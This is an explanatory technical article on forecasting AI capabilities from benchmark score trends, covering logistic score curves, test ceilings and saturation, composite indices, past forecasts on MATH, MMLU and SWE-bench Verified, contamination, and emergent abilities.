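# Forecasting AI capabilities from benchmark trends when tests saturate or returns to scale change

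## What a forecast from benchmark scores assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, such as school mathematics problems, multiple-choice science questions or bugs to fix in real software. Developers publish scores with nearly every major model and independent testers add their own, so the results form a dated record of what AI systems could do. Many forecasts of AI capability extrapolate from that record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this practice at Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations that measure AI progress. They track training compute (the computation used to train a model), benchmark performance and algorithmic efficiency over time, and then extrapolate.

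Forecasting from benchmark scores is appealing largely because it requires no theory of how AI systems work. But it assumes that the score will keep responding to its causes as it has in the past. That assumption can fail because of a change in AI development or because of the test itself.

### Making the forecast

In the simplest version, an analyst lists models by release date, keeps the best score up to each date, fits a line through those points and extends it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, define these frontier models as those that no earlier model outscored. They compared six versions of the method on 38 language models, each time fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release dates gave a typical error (root mean square) of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell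 to 8.2 points when they used a straight line to predict general capability from release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from capability. They extracted the measure of general capability from scores on several benchmarks together.

### Three links in one slope

The two-step version makes visible something that a line through raw scores hides. The yearly gain in score is a product of three rates:

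score gain per year = (growth of the driver per year) × (capability gained per unit of driver) × (score gained per unit of capability)

The driver is whatever raises scores: more training compute, better algorithms, or more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from graded attempts. Training compute is the easiest to quantify. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 openly available models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Within a family, capability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added roughly the same amount of capability. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

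Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this relation as C = k·log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain per unit of log compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Their central estimates are 0.168 for k, with natural logarithms, and a rise in b of about 0.30 capability units a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the growth of frontier training compute at fourfold to sixfold a year. At fivefold, compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units a year. Adding the 0.30 from algorithms gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. (The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because b is by construction the part of capability that compute leaves unexplained.)

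If compute growth fell to about 2.2-fold a year, half its former pace on the log scale, capability would rise by 0.43 units a year, a quarter more slowly than before. Capability would also rise by 0.43 units a year if compute kept growing fivefold and k halved. On a benchmark where the best models had climbed from 50% to 75%, scores would rise about a quarter more slowly even if capability growth stayed the same, as the next formula shows. A plot of scores against dates bends in the same way in all three cases. To find out which one occurred, an analyst needs separate evidence about compute, k, or the test.

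Forecasters often leave the drivers of progress out of their models. Pimpale and colleagues use release date instead, reasoning that it captures both growing compute and improving algorithms. Extrapolating a trend over release dates assumes that both continue at their past pace and that no new driver appears. Pimpale and colleagues note that their forecasts ignore the extra computation that models such as OpenAI's o1 use while answering, and so may be too low.

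### From capability to score

The usual formula for the link between capability and score comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to language models question by question and traces it to work by Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks:

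S = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

S is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so a is large. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a single number per model from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two have the same difficulty on the index, but a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

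The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so by the chain rule

dS/dC = a·S(1 − S)

The sensitivity of the score to capability peaks at a/4 when the score is 50%, then drops to 0.09a at 90% and about 0.01a at 99%. A small gain in capability therefore raises the score about one twenty-fifth as much at 99% as at 50%.

If capability, measured in logits (the units of a(C − D)), rises by exactly one logit a year from a score of 50%, the yearly scores are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A forecaster who has only the first two scores sees a gain of 23 points a year, and a line through them passes 100% early in the third year and reaches 119% by the end of it. A forecaster who fits only the last two scores sees a gain of 3 points a year, an eighth of the earlier pace, and may well conclude that progress has stalled, even though capability is still growing at the same rate. Projected backwards, that slope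 implies that models took fifteen years to climb from 50% to 95%, when they took three.

On the lower half of the curve, the error is in the opposite direction. Growth of one logit a year from a score of 5% gives roughly 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, which looks like acceleration. Other measures are also hard to forecast because an early S-curve resembles an exponential. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits an exponential to the time horizon, and says that the start of any levelling curve looks so similar that nobody can predict a plateau before the levelling begins. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve instead and forecasts a plateau in the near future. Both forecasts depend mostly on the choice of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI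 Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. This is evidence against a plateau by that date, but an early S-curve remains hard to distinguish from an exponential.

### Ceilings and saturation

Scores on many tests cannot approach 100%, as the formula so far allows, because some questions have a wrong answer key and a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates a separate ceiling for each question. For one mislabelled question in RewardBench 2, the estimated ceiling was 0.73, and a curve that falls to zero for the strongest models fit the answers better than one that rises to 1.

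For a benchmark with ceiling L, the score becomes S = L·σ(a(C − D)) and the sensitivity becomes a·S(1 − S/L), which falls to zero as S approaches L. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, which is 25% with four options because guessing earns that much. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores over time. The curves level off at 94% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

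Such estimates are unreliable. On MMLU, the levelling curve fitted only slightly better than a straight line, with an AIC of 25.9 against 27.0. AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better. On GPQA Diamond, the levelling curve fitted much better, with 16.7 against 29.6. On the programming test HumanEval, where scores had not yet levelled off, the best-fitting curve had a ceiling of 104%, an impossible score.

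The table repeats the one-logit-a-year example with a ceiling of 94%. Its last column shows the capability an analyst would infer from those scores if they assumed L = 1. Pimpale and colleagues assumed this for every benchmark except one.

| Year | True capability above difficulty (logits) | Score if ceiling is 100% | Score if ceiling is 94% | Capability inferred from the 94% column with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
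| 0 | 0 | 50% | 47% | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 83% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 92% | 2.5 |

The inferred yearly gain shrinks from 0.9 logits to 0.3, although the true gain is always 1, and the inferred capability can never pass 2.75 logits however good the models become. The logistic correction was meant to remove the false stall, but it brings the stall back if the assumed ceiling is too high. If the assumed ceiling is too low, progress appears to speed up instead. A score of 93% places a model 2.6 logits above the test's difficulty if the ceiling is 100%, 3.8 if it is 95%, and 4.5 if it is 94%. This close to the ceiling, the assumed share of faulty questions can change the estimate more than years of progress would.

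*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably distinguish the top models by their scores and those scores are close to the highest the test allows in practice. If the top models have similar scores at a lower level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

Sampling error makes models harder to separate near the top of a test. On a test of 500 questions, models at 50% and 59% differ by 2.8 standard errors, enough to be confident that one is better. If both improve in capability by the same amount, they score about 93% and 95%, which is a difference of 1.3 standard errors. Random error shrinks near the ceiling, but the score's sensitivity to capability shrinks faster. At 98%, a test needs about thirteen times as many questions as at 50% to detect the same gap in capability. Consistent with this,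 Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions tend to be less saturated. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had high or very high values on their saturation index. Some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated, because the index uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling.

### Joining easy tests to hard ones

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate in one to three years. Tracking a longer trend requires putting several benchmarks on one scale, which a composite index does by linking them through models tested on more than one.

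Two models with no test in common can be compared through a third model that took both of their tests. In Epoch AI's published data, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 17% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and no score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and no score on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini has 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. If we assume for simplicity that both tests have a slope of 1, GPT-4o mini's ability is 2.3 logits above the difficulty of GSM8K and 2.6 below that of OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME is 4.9 logits harder. GPT-5 is 2.3 logits above OTIS Mock AIME and therefore 7.2 above GSM8K. Llama 2 7B is 1.6 logits below GSM8K, which puts it 8.8 below GPT-5.

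Using a different bridging model changes the answer. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% and 1% on the same two tests, which makes the competition problems 7.0 logits harder instead of 4.9. Both bridging models scored where the curves are nearly flat, so a small difference in score implies a large difference in logits. Near the bottom, the six points between 1% and 7% equal two logits. The makers of an index therefore use the whole table of scores instead of one bridge, estimating every model's C and every benchmark's D and a together to find the values that best reproduce the table. Epoch AI also includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the curves are steep enough for scores to be informative.

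### Breaks and slope ratios

With capability on one long scale, an analyst can ask whether its trend is straight. The simplest alternative to a single line is a piecewise linear trend, two straight segments that meet at a date τ:

C(t) = C₀ + βt, for t up to τ

C(t) = C₀ + βτ + rβ(t − τ), for t after τ

The trend's slope changes from β to rβ at the break date τ, and r is called the slope ratio. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means that the pace of progress doubled. Trends can also break in level, when capability jumps at one date and then resumes its old slope. A jump is a milder problem for forecasters because a forecast that misses it stays wrong by a fixed amount. A forecast that misses a doubling of the slope falls behind each year by another year's worth of progress at the old pace. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with a change in slope to frontier models and placed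 the break in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95.

The zero and the unit of an index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have picked any other two numbers. The ratio of two slopes is the same whichever numbers are picked, which is why Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute slopes meaningless but treats a relative change in slope as faster or slower progress. The ratio does change when raw score replaces capability. In the one-logit-a-year example, the last year's gain divided by the first year's is 1 for capability and about one-eighth for the score.

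### A change in AI or in the instrument

All of this depends on the logistic curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that the curve determines the size of every capability gain. It makes a rise from 27% to 50% equal to a rise from 88% to 95% because of its formula, whatever the models are like. There is some evidence for the curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that David Owen's 2024 comparison found a logistic link between a model's scale and its benchmark score to be the most accurate. But Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data equally well. On a straight line, the rise from 88% to 95% is less than a third of the rise from 27% to 50%, and scores of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% would mean a real slowdown.

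For a single benchmark near its ceiling, the scores alone don't seem to be enough to answer this objection. A composite index handles it better, because a model at the top of one test is often in the middle of another. The essay grants that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, since the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. Its more serious objection is about which tests get built. Designers build benchmarks that separate the models available at the time. If new benchmarks come to span a narrower or wider range of ability, the index can speed up or slow down even though the pace of AI progress hasn't changed. The statistical fit can separate these effects only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted and stretched, which is doubtful. Most models also score near zero on new hard tests at first, and Ho and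 colleagues think that their method then somewhat overestimates the difficulty.

The choice of tasks in a test can also make scores jump. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* discusses FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points there may mean that a new training method improved mathematical ability in general, or that the model learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

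A real change in capability growth should still look different in the data from an artefact. A real change should appear at about the same date on every broad benchmark where frontier models score in the middle range. A slowdown caused by a test's ceiling appears near a particular score level, so it arrives in different years on different tests, while progress on harder tests continues at the same pace. If new benchmarks caused a bend in an index, the bend should shrink when an analyst refits the index without them. Agreement among many benchmarks is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share designers' habits and often kinds of task. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* guesses that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may be worth about three independent observations.

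## Single tests that reached their ceilings: MATH, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified

In 2021 forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a best guess and a probability distribution for each date. Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the contest, reviews it in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023).

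### MATH and MMLU

Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam whose growth curve levels off at about 94%. The first forecasts were for June 2022.

| | Best score, 2021 | Median forecast, June 2022 | Result, June 2022 | Forecast gain (logits) | Actual gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
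| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 49.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

(The logits for MMLU account for the 25% expected from guessing.) Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while the results on the two computer-vision benchmarks fell inside theirs. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, so some intervals were narrower than the forecasters wanted, but this explains little of the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, an experienced forecasting group, to predict the 2026 MATH score without this limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above the 50.3% that a model reached in 2022.

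In percentage points, MATH scores rose 7.5 times as much as the median forecast, while MMLU scores rose 2.4 times as much. Some of this difference comes from the logistic curve, which steepens as scores rise from MATH's starting point of 6.9%. In logits, the factors are 3.9 for MATH and 2.3 for MMLU. If progress on MATH had beaten the forecast only by MMLU's logit factor of 2.3, the score would have reached about 26%, so the curve does not explain the remaining 24 points of the actual score.

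The explanation is Minerva, a Google language model trained further on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Google published the result on the day the forecasts came due, raising the record from about 7% to 50%. If the forecasts had come due a day earlier, their median of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters also had almost no trend to extend, because the MATH results available in mid-2021 came almost entirely from GPT-2 and GPT-3, neither of which used these techniques.

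For the 2023 round, Steinhardt registered his own forecast, listing possible improvements, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimating how much each would add. By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He had still overlooked that larger models usually train on more data too. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU a second time. When Steinhardt made his forecast, their median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% he calculated for a combination of two existing models. Two questions are too few to show that listing drivers beats extending a trend line, and the crowd on another platform, Metaculus, did slightly better than he did.

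The contest's rules also affected the result because they barred calculators, so the 84.3% that GPT-4 reached in August 2023 by writing and running code did not count. A forecast of "the MATH score" therefore applies only to one set of permitted tools, and the same model can score 15 points higher with another.

Both tests soon stopped being useful for tracking the best models. In 2021, the median forecast for the MATH score in June 2025 was 52%, with an interval of roughly 40% to 60%. By that date, a model had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. MMLU had less room to rise, since the 2023 score of 86.4% was already within eight points of the level where its growth curve flattens.

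### Predicting SWE-bench Verified from chat ratings

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report or request and the code, and has to write a change. The changed code must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the original developers' fix, and the other checks that nothing else broke.

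In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues applied their two-step method to this benchmark, with a model's Elo rating as the measure of capability. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. A lead of 100 points means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The release date predicts the rating, and the rating predicts the score:

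Elo = c·t + d

S = σ(e·Elo + f)

Here t is the release date, and c, d, e and f are constants estimated from data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first equation only to frontier models and the second to all models. Substituting the first equation into the second gives S = σ(ec·t + ed + f), a logistic curve in time with a ceiling of 100%. Using Elo adds information because many more models have Elo ratings than SWE-bench scores.

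In tests on past data, Elo ratings were slightly less accurate than the capability measure drawn from several benchmarks, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because nearly every frontier model had a public rating. Elo also has no ceiling, since a better model can always win more comparisons. But it measures which answers people like in a chat, so training that makes a model better at fixing software may not raise its rating in proportion.

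They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, where elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model. The low-elicitation agent was a model with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of tasks with this setup, while the best public agent built on the same model solved 62.2%. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The high-elicitation forecast reached 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and the low-elicitation forecast reached 90% in January 2028.

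### Scores in late 2025 and 2026

The high-elicitation forecast was too high for January. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of scores reported by developers, has Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% in February 2026. Other forecasts were also too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, and survey respondents predicted 88% by the end of 2025.

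Scores then jumped in April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that document, gives the model's SWE-bench Verified score as 93.9%. The forecast date for 90% was therefore only about a month early, although the same curve had been six points too high in January.

The low-elicitation forecast, by contrast, was too low. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports independent tests of every model in the same minimal setup, with a command line as the only tool. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, scored 76.4%, 22 points above the forecast of 54%. At the forecast pace of about one logit a year, simple agents were a year ahead of the forecast. The comparison is rough because Vals AI did not use the same limits on messages and tokens. Pimpale and colleagues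 had expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents, but it had shrunk to about five.

The forecast probably left out the effect of inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. Nearly all the models in the data came from a period when developers improved models mainly through more and better pretraining. OpenAI's o1 then showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering. A model that plans, checks its work and tries again needs less help from the software around it, which is consistent with the large gain for simple agents. Pimpale and colleagues write that some of them already thought the estimates were too low for this reason.

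Something must have had the opposite effect on the best agents' scores. The high-elicitation trend may have combined gains from better models with gains from better agent software. The software had raised a single model from 33% to 62%, and such catch-up gains can't continue at the same rate. The other possibility is a ceiling. If capability had grown exactly as forecast but no model could score above 93%, the January result would have been 0.93 × 87% = 81%, almost exactly the best reported score. There was good evidence at the time for a ceiling of about 93%, or even lower.

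### Faulty tasks

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and estimates that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors, which would suggest a ceiling of 90–95%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more pessimistic audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

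The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a number-theory function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

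If those 82 tasks were unsolvable, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, as expected near such a ceiling. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

Within two months Mythos Preview had scored ten points above 83.6%. By September 2026 Vals AI had ten models at 92% or more, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. The audit was a poor guide to the ceiling because it counted tasks whose tests reject some correct solutions. The ceiling depends on the number of tasks on which every solution a model might write would fail. That number is much smaller, because the original developers' fix passes the tests, as does any solution similar enough to it.

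The benchmark seems to have been near its real ceiling by September. Vals AI sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person. In late 2025, failures rose steeply with task length. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of tasks under 15 minutes but only 40% of those lasting one to four hours. In the September results, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the tasks under 15 minutes and all 42 of the one-to-four-hour tasks. Its remaining failures were all on tasks that take a person less than an hour, where faulty tests are a more likely cause than the limits of a strong model. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

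### Saturation and contamination

A model can pass a faulty task by inferring what the developers probably did, or by remembering it because its training data included the benchmark's tasks or their solutions, which is known as contamination. Contamination can raise a score without any gain in capability and make progress look too fast, whereas saturation hides progress. Both can affect the same benchmark, and contamination can raise scores above the ceiling for a model that hasn't seen the tasks or solutions.

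SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to contamination because its projects are public and widely discussed. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models for memorized material over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had a parameter called `edit_only`. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not explicitly mention it.

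This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. Anthropic tried to find out for Mythos Preview. *SWE-bench*, another summary of the system card, describes how a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory. Anthropic then compared models' scores at different cut-offs. *Benchmark Contamination*, a companion summary, reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cut-off, so copied solutions are unlikely to explain the jump. But the method looks mainly for code and comments that match the original. It would find much less evidence of memory if a model remembered only a name such as `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself, and remembering the name may be enough to pass a task with overly strict tests.

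### How much capability the jump represents

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026 and Mythos Preview 93.9% in April. With a ceiling L, the logistic model gives the gain in capability between two scores s₁ and s₂ as

gain = ln[s₂/(L − s₂)] − ln[s₁/(L − s₁)]

The table shows this calculation for several ceilings. Its last column compares the gain with the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous half-year, converted using the same ceiling.

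| Assumed ceiling | Opus 4.6 (logits) | Mythos Preview (logits) | Gain (logits) | Years of progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 97% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 94% | 1.8 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | impossible | – | – |

Lowering the assumed ceiling from 100% to 94% nearly quadruples the estimated gain, to 5.0 logits. Both ceilings were defensible in April, given Epoch AI's estimate that 5–10% of tasks had errors. But the 5.0 figure is almost meaningless, because Mythos Preview scored only a tenth of a point, or half a task, below the 94% ceiling. The September scores rule out a ceiling below 97% unless the later models exceeded it through memorization, which leaves a gain of between 1.3 and 1.8 logits.

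A harder test would have given a steadier answer at the time. On SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark that OpenAI now recommends, *Claude Mythos Preview* gives a rise from 53.4% to 77.8% between the same two models. That is 1.1 logits with a ceiling of 100% and 1.3 with a ceiling of 95%. The same change of ceiling more than doubles the gain on SWE-bench Verified. (A logit on one test is not the same amount of capability as a logit on another, because the tests have different slopes, so only the sensitivity to the ceiling is comparable.)

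Even the smallest figure in the last column looks too large. *How good is Mythos?* compares the model with past trends on many benchmarks and finds it one or two months ahead on average. Its best result was on SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead, though there is some concern about memorisation. The apparent two years of progress in two months on SWE-bench Verified is probably due more to the slow half-year before it than to an unusually large improvement. One possible explanation is that SWE-bench Verified combines two tests, one of about 418 sound tasks and one of 82 that require the model to guess something unstated. On this account, the score stalled in late 2025 because models were running out of sound tasks while still failing many of the others, and it rose again once models got better at guessing or remembering. Neither a plain logistic curve nor one with a fixed ceiling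 can represent such a pause, so a forecaster using either would mistake it for a slowdown followed by a leap.

### How common saturation is

In the terms that Akhtar and colleagues use, the pause at 81% was stagnation rather than saturation. Telling the two apart in advance is difficult, as their own index shows. For a benchmark with n questions, the index compares the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with the standard error of that gap:

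R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues set the threshold for saturation at 0.7, which 29 of their 60 benchmarks reached. When calculating the standard error, they replace the number of tasks with its square root to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A test of 500 tasks is therefore treated as if it had about 22.

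Applied to Vals AI's scores, this formula gives 0.98 for the five best models of 2025, which scored between 74.8% and 76.4%, and 0.92 for the five best in September 2026, which scored between 95.4% and 97.0%. The benchmark therefore looks slightly more saturated in 2025, when the top scores were about 20 points lower. With the true number of tasks, the values are 0.71 and 0.17, and the September scores no longer count as saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full n, the ranking of benchmarks stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks remained in the same one of five categories. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends heavily on how one counts questions, while comparisons between benchmarks depend on it less.

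The comparisons offer little support for the usual remedies for saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

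Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, but this difference could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. Expert curation was the most promising design feature. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, still separated the best models after years of use.

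## Training compute: why the gain from each tenfold increase is not fixed

A forecaster can relate scores to training compute instead of extending a trend over time. This lets developers train a series of small models cheaply, fit a curve to the results, and estimate how well a much larger model will perform before paying to train it. The method works well for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text. The part of the loss that can still fall usually shrinks by about the same fraction with each tenfold increase in compute.

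Benchmark scores are less regular. David Owen's 2024 study favoured an S-shaped relationship between scale and score. Ho and colleagues cite it for the warning that scores are especially hard to forecast before they reach the steep part of the curve.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Some abilities seemed to be missing from small models and to appear abruptly in large ones. Researchers called these abilities emergent. If the jumps were real, no curve fitted to small models could predict them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

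Their argument starts from a model's loss on each token. If the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the probability of a correct token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is negative. Suppose a test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are correct, as in adding two long numbers. If errors on different tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, the score is

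accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

The table works this out for five-token answers, assuming that the loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in size.

| Model size | Probability of a correct token | Score if all five tokens must be correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 25% | 0.1% | 3.8 |
| 10× | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 100× | 71% | 18% | 1.5 |
| 1,000× | 84% | 42% | 0.8 |
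| 10,000× | 92% | 65% | 0.4 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would most likely score zero and seem to lack the ability. A forecaster who extended the 3-point gain between the first two models would predict 6% for the third, which scores 18%. But the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the smallest model onward.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with scale, but the number of token errors in the same outputs fell smoothly. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules: an exact match with the target text, and all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice questions.

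Later work disputes that scoring explains every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures and still found that improvement began only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where jumps remain under other metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random starting point. The models' results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error, so some training runs apparently learn a skill that otherwise identical runs miss. A forecast of such a skill from a few small runs can fail under any metric.

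### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option out of four. The model answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but fails if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option.

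One study of five model families and twelve benchmarks measured how closely a model's score on each question followed its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test that is the study's main example, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong reduced it further. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because shifts of probability among wrong options need not cancel out. The problem also affects some continuous scores, which may partly explain why thresholds persist on multiple-choice exams.

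### The size of the errors

Despite these difficulties, forecasts over a modest range of compute can be quite accurate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a curve with two constants for each benchmark:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy (corrected for guessing where necessary), C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants. The formula has the same form as the one for exact-match accuracy above, with answer length absorbed into A.

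Even if this law holds perfectly, the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds depends on the starting score. If α is 0.3, a model that starts at 25% gains 25, 21, 13 and 8 points from four successive tenfold increases, reaching 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. The score is most sensitive to compute at 37%, rather than at 50% as on a logistic curve.

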